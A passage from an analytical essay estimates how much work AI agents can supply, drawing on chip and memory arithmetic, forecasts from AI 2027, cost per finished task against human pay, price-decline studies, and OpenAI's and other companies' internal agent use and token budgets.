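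His summary and detailed table don't match. The summary has 1 million copies each producing 500 words per second, or about 670 million tokens per second in total. The table has 600,000 copies each producing 430 tokens per second in the last quarter of 2027, or 258 million in total. He seems to assume that humans think at 10 words per second. At that rate, the summary's figures are equivalent to 50 million people thinking around the clock, and the table's to 19 million.

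#### Copies against speed

The forecast treats the number of copies and their speed as a choice. Dean worked through both extremes for 1,000 inference chips of a kind he expected AI companies to design for themselves by 2027. Each chip would have 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and could read 720 TB per second. The model would have 10 trillion weights, which would take up 5 TB.

To run as many copies as possible, the company puts one instance of the model on each chip and fills 11 TB of the remaining memory with KV caches, enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens each. Each step reads 16 TB of weights and caches, so each session gets $720/16 = 45$ tokens per second. The 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies.

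To run copies as fast as possible, the company instead spreads each instance over 10 chips and serves only 10 sessions on it. A step now reads 5.3 TB at 7,200 TB per second, so each session gets about 1,350 tokens per second, but the 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies.

| | Most copies | Fastest copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
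| Total tokens per second | 20 million | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times faster divides the number of copies by 440 and total output by about 15. Dean placed the company between the extremes, with 300,000 copies each running at 230 tokens per second in early 2027.

The cache sizes look too large. Dividing 11 TB among 440 sessions gives each one 25 gigabytes (GB) for 20,000 tokens, while Kimi K2.6, a smaller model, needs only 0.7 GB for the same number. But agents' contexts are much longer than Dean assumed, with a median of 142,000 tokens in SemiAnalysis's recordings of Claude Code. At Kimi's rate, a session of that length would need about 5 GB, so the two differences partly cancel.

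#### How the inputs compare with events

The hardware and financial forecasts have held up well so far:

| Input | Forecast in April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million |
| Yearly growth of the world stock | 2.25× | 2.6× in the year to mid-2026 |
| Leading company's stock in 2025 | 1 million on average | 1.7 million at year-end (OpenAI) |
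| Leading company's compute spending in 2026 | $30–40 billion | nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter (Anthropic) |
| Leading company's revenue by late 2026 | $50 billion a year | $65 billion a year (Anthropic) |

Epoch AI first put the world stock at 15 million H100-equivalents, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026, and later at 20 million. The first count was somewhat below Dean's forecast, and the second is slightly above it. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, compared with Dean's forecast of 100 million.

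The spending comparison makes the forecast look slightly better than it should, because Anthropic's costs were rising quickly and its total spending for 2026 will be less than four times its third-quarter spending. The revenue comparison is more clearly favourable, since by October Anthropic's revenue had already passed the level forecast for the end of the year.

AI capabilities have advanced more slowly than the scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events in 2025 moved at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace. At 65%, the scenario's rapid takeover of AI research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and the group expected that slower growth in training compute and staff would delay it further.

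Later evidence also suggests that the models fall well short of a full researcher. OpenAI's agents still complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. In the scenario, AI codes better than any person by early 2027, so little time remains for that prediction to come true.

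This affects the value of the copies more than their number. Dean assumed that AI-driven research would shrink the best model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027, which would reduce the compute needed to run it. But most of the growth in total output over that year comes from having 2.5 times as many chips. Without the smaller model, output would still rise from 69 million tokens per second to about 170 million, compared with 258 million in the forecast. The company could still run hundreds of thousands of fast copies, but each would be a much less capable researcher.

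The largest publicly described groups of agents have been smaller. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together on a famous maths problem in September 2026. But that was one project, and OpenAI could have been running many more agents on other work.

Dean's number of copies also fits the estimate from memory supply. The company in the scenario would run its researchers on 6% of a 15 to 20% share of the world's chips, or about 1% of the total. One percent of 33 to 171 million agents is 330,000 to 1.7 million, a range that includes both of his figures. However, he expects much faster agents. If those in the 2026 estimate write 35 to 100 tokens per second, each of his would produce 4 to 19 times as many. Chips designed for inference partly justify his higher speeds, but the two estimates still differ widely in output.

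### Which assumptions drive the spread

| Method | Hardware | One worker means | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain arithmetic | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | $10^{15}$ operations per second, all day | 116,000 |
| Reused training chips | GPT-4's training cluster | 10 tokens per second | 300,000 |
| Thinking speed | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 240,000 tokens a day | 79 million |
| Finished software tasks | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 0.8–8 million tokens a day | 2.4–24 million |
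| Fixed writing speed | World's inference chips, early 2026 | 100 tokens per second | 6.8 million |
| *AI 2027* forecast | 1% of the world's chips, end of 2027 | 10 words per second, all day | 19–50 million |
| Memory supply, leading models | All chips shipped in 2025–27 | 40 agent-hours a week | 140–720 million |
| Memory supply, DeepSeek V4 Pro | All chips shipped in 2025–27 | 40 agent-hours a week | 8 billion |

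Differences in hardware can account for the entire gap between Epoch AI's estimates of 7 million and 140 to 720 million workers. The earlier estimate covers 480,000 H100-equivalents. The later one covers about 33 million GB300s, which have the arithmetic speed of roughly 83 million H100s, or 170 times that of the earlier hardware. Scaling up 7 million workers by that factor would give 1.2 billion. For the same amount of hardware, the later estimate is therefore lower by a factor of between 2 and 9.

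For a fixed stock of chips, the choice of model matters most in the memory-supply estimate. Switching from the most demanding leading model to DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the number of agents by almost 60, but V4 Pro will fail at some tasks that the better model can do. A company with a lot of routine work might still prefer the 1.9 billion agents that V4 Pro allows, though they wouldn't help a company that has a few hard problems.

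The token-based estimates depend most on the number of tokens in a working day. That number ranges from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33, while the two ways of estimating OpenAI's daily output differ by at most a factor of six. Better chip counts would therefore barely narrow the result. Measuring how many tokens current agents use per hour of finished human work would help much more, especially outside software, because the range from METR's tasks is for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on work that suits AI unusually well.

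Those measurements would also have to include failed attempts, because an agent that succeeds half the time uses twice as many tokens for each completed task. None of the published estimates subtracts the hours people spend directing agents and checking their work. If 7 million AI workers needed one hour of supervision for every ten hours of work, supervising them would occupy 700,000 people full time, many times the staff of any AI company.

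## What AI work costs per task compared with human work

Even with enough hardware to run millions of agents, AI will do little work if people can do the same jobs for less. The relevant cost to an employer is that of a finished task, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking for failures.

### Cost per finished task

$$\text{cost per finished task} = \frac{\text{cost of one attempt} + \text{cost of checking it}}{\text{success rate}}$$

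An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, and someone has to check each one. In *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), Erol, El and colleagues compared the expected cost of a correct answer from a model, which includes the cost of failed attempts, with the cost of a human expert. They found that common techniques for spending more compute on each answer rarely lowered this expected cost much.

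Suppose a person who costs $120 an hour can do a task in one hour. An agent attempts it for $2 and succeeds 40% of the time, and checking each attempt takes the person half an hour, or $60:

$$\frac{\$2 + \$60}{0.4} = \$155$$

The agent's attempt costs one-sixtieth of the person's pay, but the employer still loses $35 on every finished task. Even if the agent were free, the cost per finished task would fall only to $150. Shortening the human check to 20 minutes instead would reduce the cost to $105, and if software could do the checking, for example by running tests, it would be about $5.

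The formula assumes that the check catches every failure and rejects no good work, that failures do no damage, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. The last assumption is often badly wrong. *h1* (2026) reports results on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems that an AI has to solve with proofs software can verify. Eight attempts at one problem produced seven valid proofs, and eight at another produced one. At those rates, the problems need an average of 1.1 and 8 attempts per valid proof, or 4.6 across the two. Using their combined success rate of 50% would give an average of only two. These two problems added about $5,800 to the bill, compared with about $6,200 for everything else.

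An employer can avoid endless retries by letting the agent try once and giving the failures to a person. If $a$ is the cost of an attempt, $c$ the cost of checking, $p$ the success rate and $H$ the cost of the person, this saves money when:

$$a + c + (1-p)H < H, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{a+c}{p} < H$$

This is the same condition as before, so the formula still shows whether a first attempt is worthwhile, even when a second would be hopeless.

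The cost of checking also affects which model to buy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* gives average costs on Artificial Analysis's test suite of $1.04 per task for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Suppose Sol succeeds half the time. If each check costs $60, Fable 5 needs a success rate of only 51.4% to match Sol's cost per finished task. If checking is free, Sol costs $2.08 per finished task, and Fable 5 would cost more even if it never failed. Cheap models therefore suit work that software can check. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that the newer Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

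### Physics calculations for under $3

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, without hints, on 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. The agents could search the web and write programs, and most problems had a time limit of eight hours. The table adds two columns to the published results: the cost per solved problem, and the same cost if checking each attempt took $60 of a person's time.

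| Agent's model | Solved, out of 50 | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved problem | With a $60 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 | $64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 | $70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 | $91 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 | $113 |
| GLM 5.3 (at list price) | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 | $158 |

DeepSeek is the cheapest without checking, but Astra costs little more than half as much once a person has to examine every answer.

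Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Eight hours at $120 an hour would cost $960, about 400 times Astra's cost per solved problem, or 15 times if the $60 check is included. The 15-fold figure is more realistic, though half an hour of checking may be too little. The graders already had the answers, whereas a physicist using a new result would have to verify it, perhaps by redoing much of the calculation.

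The estimate of human cost is also rough, because nobody timed a group of experts on the 50 problems. One contributor took about a day to adapt a calculation from an earlier paper, and other experts would have needed several days to reconstruct it. Experts also make mistakes. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found subtle errors in their own reference solutions. A fair comparison would also divide the expert's cost by the expert's success rate.

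The $2.37 is the cost of a calculation that somebody has already chosen and defined. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach this stage only after deciding which theory to study and which questions to ask, and that current agents are poor judges of what is interesting. So the test shows that AI is far cheaper than a physicist at one part of the job.

### Work that has to meet an employer's standard

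Epoch AI's tests on its own work cover more of what an employee does. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI graded their output by the standards it applies to people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard for an employee in the November round.

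The 65% is the share of the grading criteria met, so it can't be used as the success rate in the formula. A report that lacks a third of what it needs is unfinished, and if every attempt ends that way, the success rate is zero and no price per attempt is low enough. The draft may still save time. If a person needs five hours to repair a draft of an eight-hour task, the employer saves three hours, or $360, so it makes little difference whether the draft cost $1 or $20.

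According to OpenAI's own comparisons, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed a benchmark of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of its main rival, Fable 5.2, and at about a sixth of the cost. Astra's cost per pass was therefore less than a twelfth of Fable's, but this excludes the cost of checking the work. A submission with an invented citation scores zero on the benchmark's main measure, and a law firm would have to pay someone to look for such errors.

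On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable and scored 5.5 percentage points higher. This probably exaggerates the cost gap, because OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning effort and Astra at a setting called "xhigh", and the last step up in effort usually adds a lot of cost for a small gain in score. The scores also cover different numbers of tasks, 113 for Fable and 122 for Astra.

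### Why long tasks can cost more than a person

Longer tasks cost more to attempt in METR's tests. In a December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord analysed a METR chart of the longest tasks that models could complete half the time at different levels of spending. He divided the cost of an attempt by the hours a person would need for the task. On this measure, METR's human software engineers cost about $120 an hour.

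| Model | Cost per human hour, shorter tasks | Cost per human hour, near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |

GPT-5's two figures are for tasks of about 45 minutes and two hours. An attempt therefore cost about $10 on the shorter task and $240 on the longer one, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Half the attempts failed, so a completed 45-minute task cost about $20, well below the engineer's $90, and a completed two-hour task cost about $480, twice the engineer's $240. The GPT-5 costs exclude any checking of its work.

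These models are now old. Ord also notes that METR estimated the OpenAI models' prices from those of an earlier model, o1, and he suspects the estimates are several times too high. If the true prices were a quarter of those on the chart, GPT-5 would have cost half as much as the engineer on the two-hour task. The steep rise with task length would remain, because it appears for Grok 4 too.

A rising failure rate adds to the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent costs $2 for each hour of human work it attempts, completes half of two-hour tasks, and runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour. Its success rate is then $2^{-L/2}$ for a task of $L$ hours:

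| Length of task | Success rate | AI cost per finished task | Human cost at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | $8 | $240 |
| 8 hours | 6.25% | $256 | $960 |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | $8,192 | $1,920 |

Checking can then save money. If the employer divides the 16-hour task into eight parts and pays $20 to check each attempt at a part, the total is $8 \times (\$4 + \$20)/0.5 = \$384$. This works only if the parts can be done separately and a ten-minute check is enough to find the mistakes.

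Real success rates seem to fall more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure per hour would predict. When OpenAI's research tasks doubled in length, its agents' success rate fell from 46% to 35%. A constant risk would have squared the success rate, giving 21%.

Ord concluded that the most capable agents might be too expensive to use when they first appear, so that practical use would fall increasingly behind METR's results. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that all the models he examined were among the best available when released, and that the cost of a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year afterwards. Reaching about 27% on the maths benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold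 in eight months.

At those rates, a task that costs ten times too much at first becomes affordable within 12 to 17 months. The two positions are therefore compatible for any single task, but they differ over whether the delay will grow. It would grow only if each new capability started out more overpriced than the last. Epoch AI also says prices could fall more slowly in future, because very small models may never make good general agents and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle.

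### Cheaper at a fixed score, dearer at the top

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the price decline with more data. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks in maths, science and games. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

How fast the price falls depends on the subject and on how new the capability is. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that prices fall 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for maths. The price of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter when the score is first reached, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

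Their most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. A version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year. This is far above the average rate, so forecasters shouldn't assume the same rate for older capabilities or other kinds of work.

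A second study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern but slower declines. It combined records of token prices with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition maths. Earlier estimates by Epoch AI ranged from 9- to 900-fold a year, partly because Epoch AI used the price per token and so missed the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

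The study's most relevant benchmark for AI labour is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software. The central estimate is that prices on this benchmark fall 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%. The evidence for rapid price declines is strong for exam questions but weak for the work that agents do.

Over the same period, the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of using the best-scoring model at each date grew between 3- and 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. This can happen even as the price of a given ability falls. Suppose last year's best model did a task for $1. A small new model may now do the same task for 10 cents, while the new best model costs $3 a task and can also do harder ones.

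The second trend hasn't held for every release since then. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that the cost per task on Artificial Analysis's test suite rose from $3.14 for Claude Fable 5 to $3.69 for its successor, Fable 5.1. But OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut token prices by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens.

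#### Which trend determines the amount of labour

For work that existing models can already do, the price at a fixed score is the better guide, but not all of a price decline creates extra labour. Gundlach and colleagues separated the decline into the effects of cheaper hardware, better models and software, and shrinking profit margins. Open models have many competing providers, so their prices should stay close to costs, and those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.4 for cheaper hardware leaves about threefold a year from better models and software. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the faster decline in closed models' prices to shrinking margins.

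Only the threefold yearly improvement from better models lets the same chips do more work. Smaller profit margins make agents affordable to more customers but add no capacity, and estimates of growth in inference capacity already include better hardware. If hardware capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, and better models triple the work that the same hardware can do, the number of tasks of a fixed difficulty that the world's chips can do grows about tenfold a year.

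The outlook is much worse for work that always needs the newest model. If chip time per task rose threefold a year, the lowest estimate for the best models, almost all of the 3.3-fold growth in capacity would go into doing tasks better or doing harder ones, and the number of tasks would barely change. If chip time per task rose 18-fold, the number of tasks would fall. However, those estimates rest on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra is a clear exception. AI labour will probably grow fastest in routine work, where customers can switch to smaller models and keep the savings.

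### Why price is a poor measure of compute

An API list price includes the developer's profit margin, which can change without any change in the chips. In Chandra and colleagues' test with web access, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each processed about a billion tokens, more than 96% of them from a cache. At list prices, GLM's tokens cost $312 and DeepSeek's cost $37. GLM may need more computing per token, but the eightfold gap could also reflect what each company chose to charge.

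Subscriptions distort the comparison further, because the same computation can cost much less on a flat-rate plan than at list price. The researchers paid $180 for a GLM coding plan that covered two rounds of tests, when the same tokens would have cost $683 at list price. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports an even larger discount for an AI system that writes computer-checked proofs, which cost less than $5 per problem on a Claude Code subscription, against about $29 at list price. Providers may be losing money on these heavy users and recovering it from subscribers who use little of their allowance, or list prices may be far above cost.

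The largest discounts are for cached tokens. The Decoder gives GPT-5.6 Sol's prices as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with 90% off input read from a cache. At those prices, ignoring the fee for storing new text in the cache, the median coding request in SemiAnalysis's recordings (about 142,000 tokens in and 444 out) would cost:

| | Nothing cached | 99% of input cached |
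|---|---|---|
| Cached input | – | $0.070 |
| New input | $0.710 | $0.007 |
| Output | $0.013 | $0.013 |
| Total | $0.72 | $0.09 |

Caching cuts the price eightfold, but it cuts the arithmetic more than twentyfold on a model like Kimi K2.6. It doesn't reduce the memory that the session needs. Chandra and colleagues note that the share of input that comes from the cache varies with conditions at the provider. The same agent can therefore cost different amounts for the same work.

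Price trends for agents are especially uncertain. Cached tokens make up much of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified, but Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for them, so they used current prices for every date.

A task's price can still give a rough upper limit on the chip time behind it, if the seller isn't making a loss. Astra's $2.33 per physics problem would rent a B300 chip for about 13 minutes at the late-November price of $10.85 an hour. If OpenAI's costs were similar and its price covered them, each problem used at most the equivalent of 13 minutes on one chip, so a chip running all day could attempt at least 110 problems. If OpenAI paid half that rent, the limit would be 26 minutes per problem, and the chip could attempt at least about 55 a day.

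## Agent use measured inside OpenAI and other companies

Cheap agents add little labour unless people find work for them. The best evidence on how much work people find comes from OpenAI's research organisation, which OpenAI described in two reports, in September and November 2026. Staff there have "broad, low-friction access" to agents, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

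In these reports, OpenAI measures its own use of agents, a product it also sells. *The work now within reach* (2026), an OpenAI essay for business customers, uses the September figure for agent runtime to argue that more work has become worth doing. The reports aren't simply advertising, since they include unflattering results such as the low success rate for code that serves models, but no outsider has checked the figures.

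### Agent time and spending at OpenAI

| 2026 | Agent-workdays | Median researcher's use per day | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | | about $50 | |
| May | 0.5 per researcher per calendar day | | |
| June | | about $150 | |
| Mid-August | 3.1 per human workday | $600 | $7,000 |
| September | | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The dollar figures show each researcher's use at API list prices. The April and June values are approximate because the software developer Simon Willison (2026) read them off OpenAI's chart. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

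The table gives agent-workdays in two different units. The August figure is per workday of human labour, whereas the October figure is per calendar day, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) makes clear. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is equivalent to about 8 per human workday. On that assumption, agent time grew about 2.6-fold between August and October, compared with 1.8-fold if the units are ignored. The same conversion turns May's 0.5 into 0.7, which fits OpenAI's statement that total agent runtime was below total human labour before June.

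An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is 45.6 agent-hours, or nearly two agents running around the clock for every researcher. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In June, only the heaviest 1% of users across OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day, and four months later the average researcher ran about three quarters of that.

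Median spending rose fourfold between mid-August and October, faster than agent time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the recent increase partly to more activity, but also to more expensive models and to changes in how the models and the software around them behave. A fourfold increase in spending therefore doesn't mean four times as much work, or even four times as much chip time.

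The two kinds of figure shouldn't be combined either. Dividing $2,400 by 45.6 hours gives about $53 per agent-hour, but the $2,400 is what the median researcher used, while the 45.6 hours is an average that a few very heavy users pull up. The percentiles show that average spending must be higher. A tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and another 40% used at least $2,400, so the average was at least:

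$$0.1 \times \$23{,}000 + 0.4 \times \$2{,}400 = \$3{,}260$$

That would make the cost at least $71 per agent-hour. If spending followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for very unequal quantities, the average would be about $11,000 a day and an agent-hour would cost about $250. OpenAI would have to publish average spending to show the actual cost.

### What the agents accomplished

Agents succeeded unaided on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents were likely to fail, success rates would rise even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI can't separate the two effects.

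The tasks themselves vary enormously. These are the unaided success rates for some of them, from August to mid-October:

| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene. If those tasks would otherwise have failed, human help more than doubled the number that agents finished. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. This may have excluded the tasks agents do worst, those with no clear right answer.

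Some effects can be observed without judging success. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the computing power available for experiments had also grown.

The effect on finished models is harder to see. OpenAI's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of an Epoch AI capability index, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, although agent time grew more than tenfold over that period. But most of that growth came after May 2026, too late to affect a rate measured since the previous August much, and new research takes months to reach a released model.

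Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR, the testing organisation, found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) cautions that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. In spring, before the surge in agent use, *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at leading labs.

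### Why an agent-workday isn't a human workday

If an agent-workday were worth a human workday, running eight agent-workdays for each day of human labour would have made OpenAI's research workforce nine times as large. Nothing in the results suggests an increase on that scale.

Runtime includes failed attempts, repeated work and the time of sub-agents that other agents start. It also depends on the kind of task. An agent that monitors a training run continuously for 24 hours adds three agent-workdays to the total, though a person might have checked the run for a few minutes every hour. Cunningham (2026) argues in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that two agents may not be as good as two people, even if one agent is as good as one person.

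An agent-workday can also be worth more than a human workday. An agent that takes one hour to finish a coding task that would take a person eight hours adds only an eighth of an agent-workday. The number of human workdays that an agent-workday is worth therefore depends on the work. Multiplying agent-workdays by a success rate doesn't give this number, because OpenAI measures success per task, not per hour of runtime.

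High-level planning also remained a minimal fraction of agents' output in August. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained of "AI slop" and said people came up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some of them, however, developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

### What researchers would give up to keep them

OpenAI asked 101 people what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. So they valued a given percentage of compute more than the same percentage of headcount.

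A simple model shows how much more. Suppose a team's output is proportional to $\text{compute}^a \times \text{people}^b$. If losing 30% of the compute hurts as much as losing 40% of the people, then:

$$0.7^a = 0.6^b, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{a}{b} = \frac{\ln 0.6}{\ln 0.7} \approx 1.4$$

For these teams, a small percentage increase in compute would thus raise output about 1.4 times as much as the same percentage increase in staff, which makes compute the tighter bottleneck.

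The answers also imply that the agents raise output by about 23% if doubling both compute and staff would double output, or by 67% if output is proportional to headcount. Both increases are far smaller than the raw count of agent-workdays would suggest.

This is weak evidence, because nobody had to make the trade. The respondents already had agents, which probably makes colleagues easier to give up. A team can also manage without some of its people more easily for three months than for three years. People may also confuse working faster with producing more value, so METR (2026) asked about the two separately in its own survey of AI users.

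In another poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. But at list price, the median researcher's agents cost 2.5 times as much as an engineer, who costs $960 a day at the $120 an hour that METR uses. An outside company paying list price would therefore need the agents to be a good deal better than one engineer.

### Chips as a limit inside OpenAI

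The supply of chips for running agents probably doesn't limit OpenAI's research. Even 10,000 researchers, Epoch AI's figure for the staff of all the leading developers, would keep only about 19,000 agents running on average. Li's estimate for leading models implies that a GB300 chip can run one to five agents, so those agents would need at most 19,000 chips, or about 3% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The share would be several times higher during busy hours, or if OpenAI runs its agents at unusually high speeds.

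Experiments need far more compute than the agents that write them. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research, and its experience in August supports this. In the week after OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments on 7 August, the GPUs allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of that fall by moving other work onto OpenAI's chips. They evidently had experiments waiting for compute. More agents would add to the experiments waiting unless they also chose better ones.

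Human attention is the other likely limit. Someone has to judge which results to believe, and TechRadar reports that the agents often need close supervision. Money seems to matter less, because OpenAI runs the agents on its own chips and doesn't pay list prices. Its researchers' use therefore shows how much people use agents that are nearly free to them, and few other employers can offer agents on those terms.

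### Token use and budgets at other companies

Meta came closest to OpenAI in volume. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a leaderboard built by an employee and called "Claudeonomics" covered more than 85,000 staff and showed that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. One employee used 280 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

Much of this use achieved little. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes employees who had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens and rise in the rankings, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Meta's total is a good measure of the load on the chips, but it doesn't reliably show how much useful work the agents did.

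Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices. For 85,000 employees, that is more than $4 billion a year, or about $5 per million tokens at the February rate of 70 trillion tokens a month. That price looks high for agents, because most of their tokens come from a cache at a steep discount. But according to a June memo quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Meta was on course to spend "billions on internal use alone in 2026", so the estimate may have the right order of magnitude. Meta also announced in the memo that it would set budgets and limits.

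Apple let some engineers spend $300 a day on AI until October, when it cut the limit to $200, and it plans to lower it to $100 for some teams, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*. The limit for staff outside engineering may fall from $100 to $25. The cuts may save little because few people had used the full $300, according to SMARTmania's *Apple má za sebou nejlepší rok v historii* (2026).

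Uber spent its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months, then capped each engineer's spending at $1,500 a month per tool. Willison calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Li and Bye's revenue estimate implies a price of roughly $50 per agent-hour. At that price, $1,500 a month buys about 30 agent-hours, less than the average OpenAI researcher uses in a day. The same budget would buy many more hours with cheaper models, so several companies have changed their default model as well as setting a cap.

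Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies and found no agreement on the right budget:

| Company | Limit per employee |
|---|---|
| A large US aerospace manufacturer | $250 a month |
| A large pharmaceutical company | $500 a month |
| A cybersecurity company, junior staff | $800 a month (a guideline) |
| Workday and Stripe | about $2,000 a month |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day |

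Most companies spend far less than these limits allow. Among customers of the payment-card company Ramp, which tend to be keen on technology, the median company spends $136 a year per employee on AI. The figure is about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and almost $90,000 at the 99th.

### Budgets or a lack of suitable work

A spending cap limits AI use only for employees who reach it. At the aerospace manufacturer, some employees used up their $250 in four days, so the budget was clearly limiting them. Budgets also limited use at Uber, at least among its heaviest users. But Huang and colleagues found that at many companies, most employees stay far below their cap. Raising the cap or adding chips would produce almost no extra AI labour there, unless lower prices or better models made new kinds of work worthwhile.

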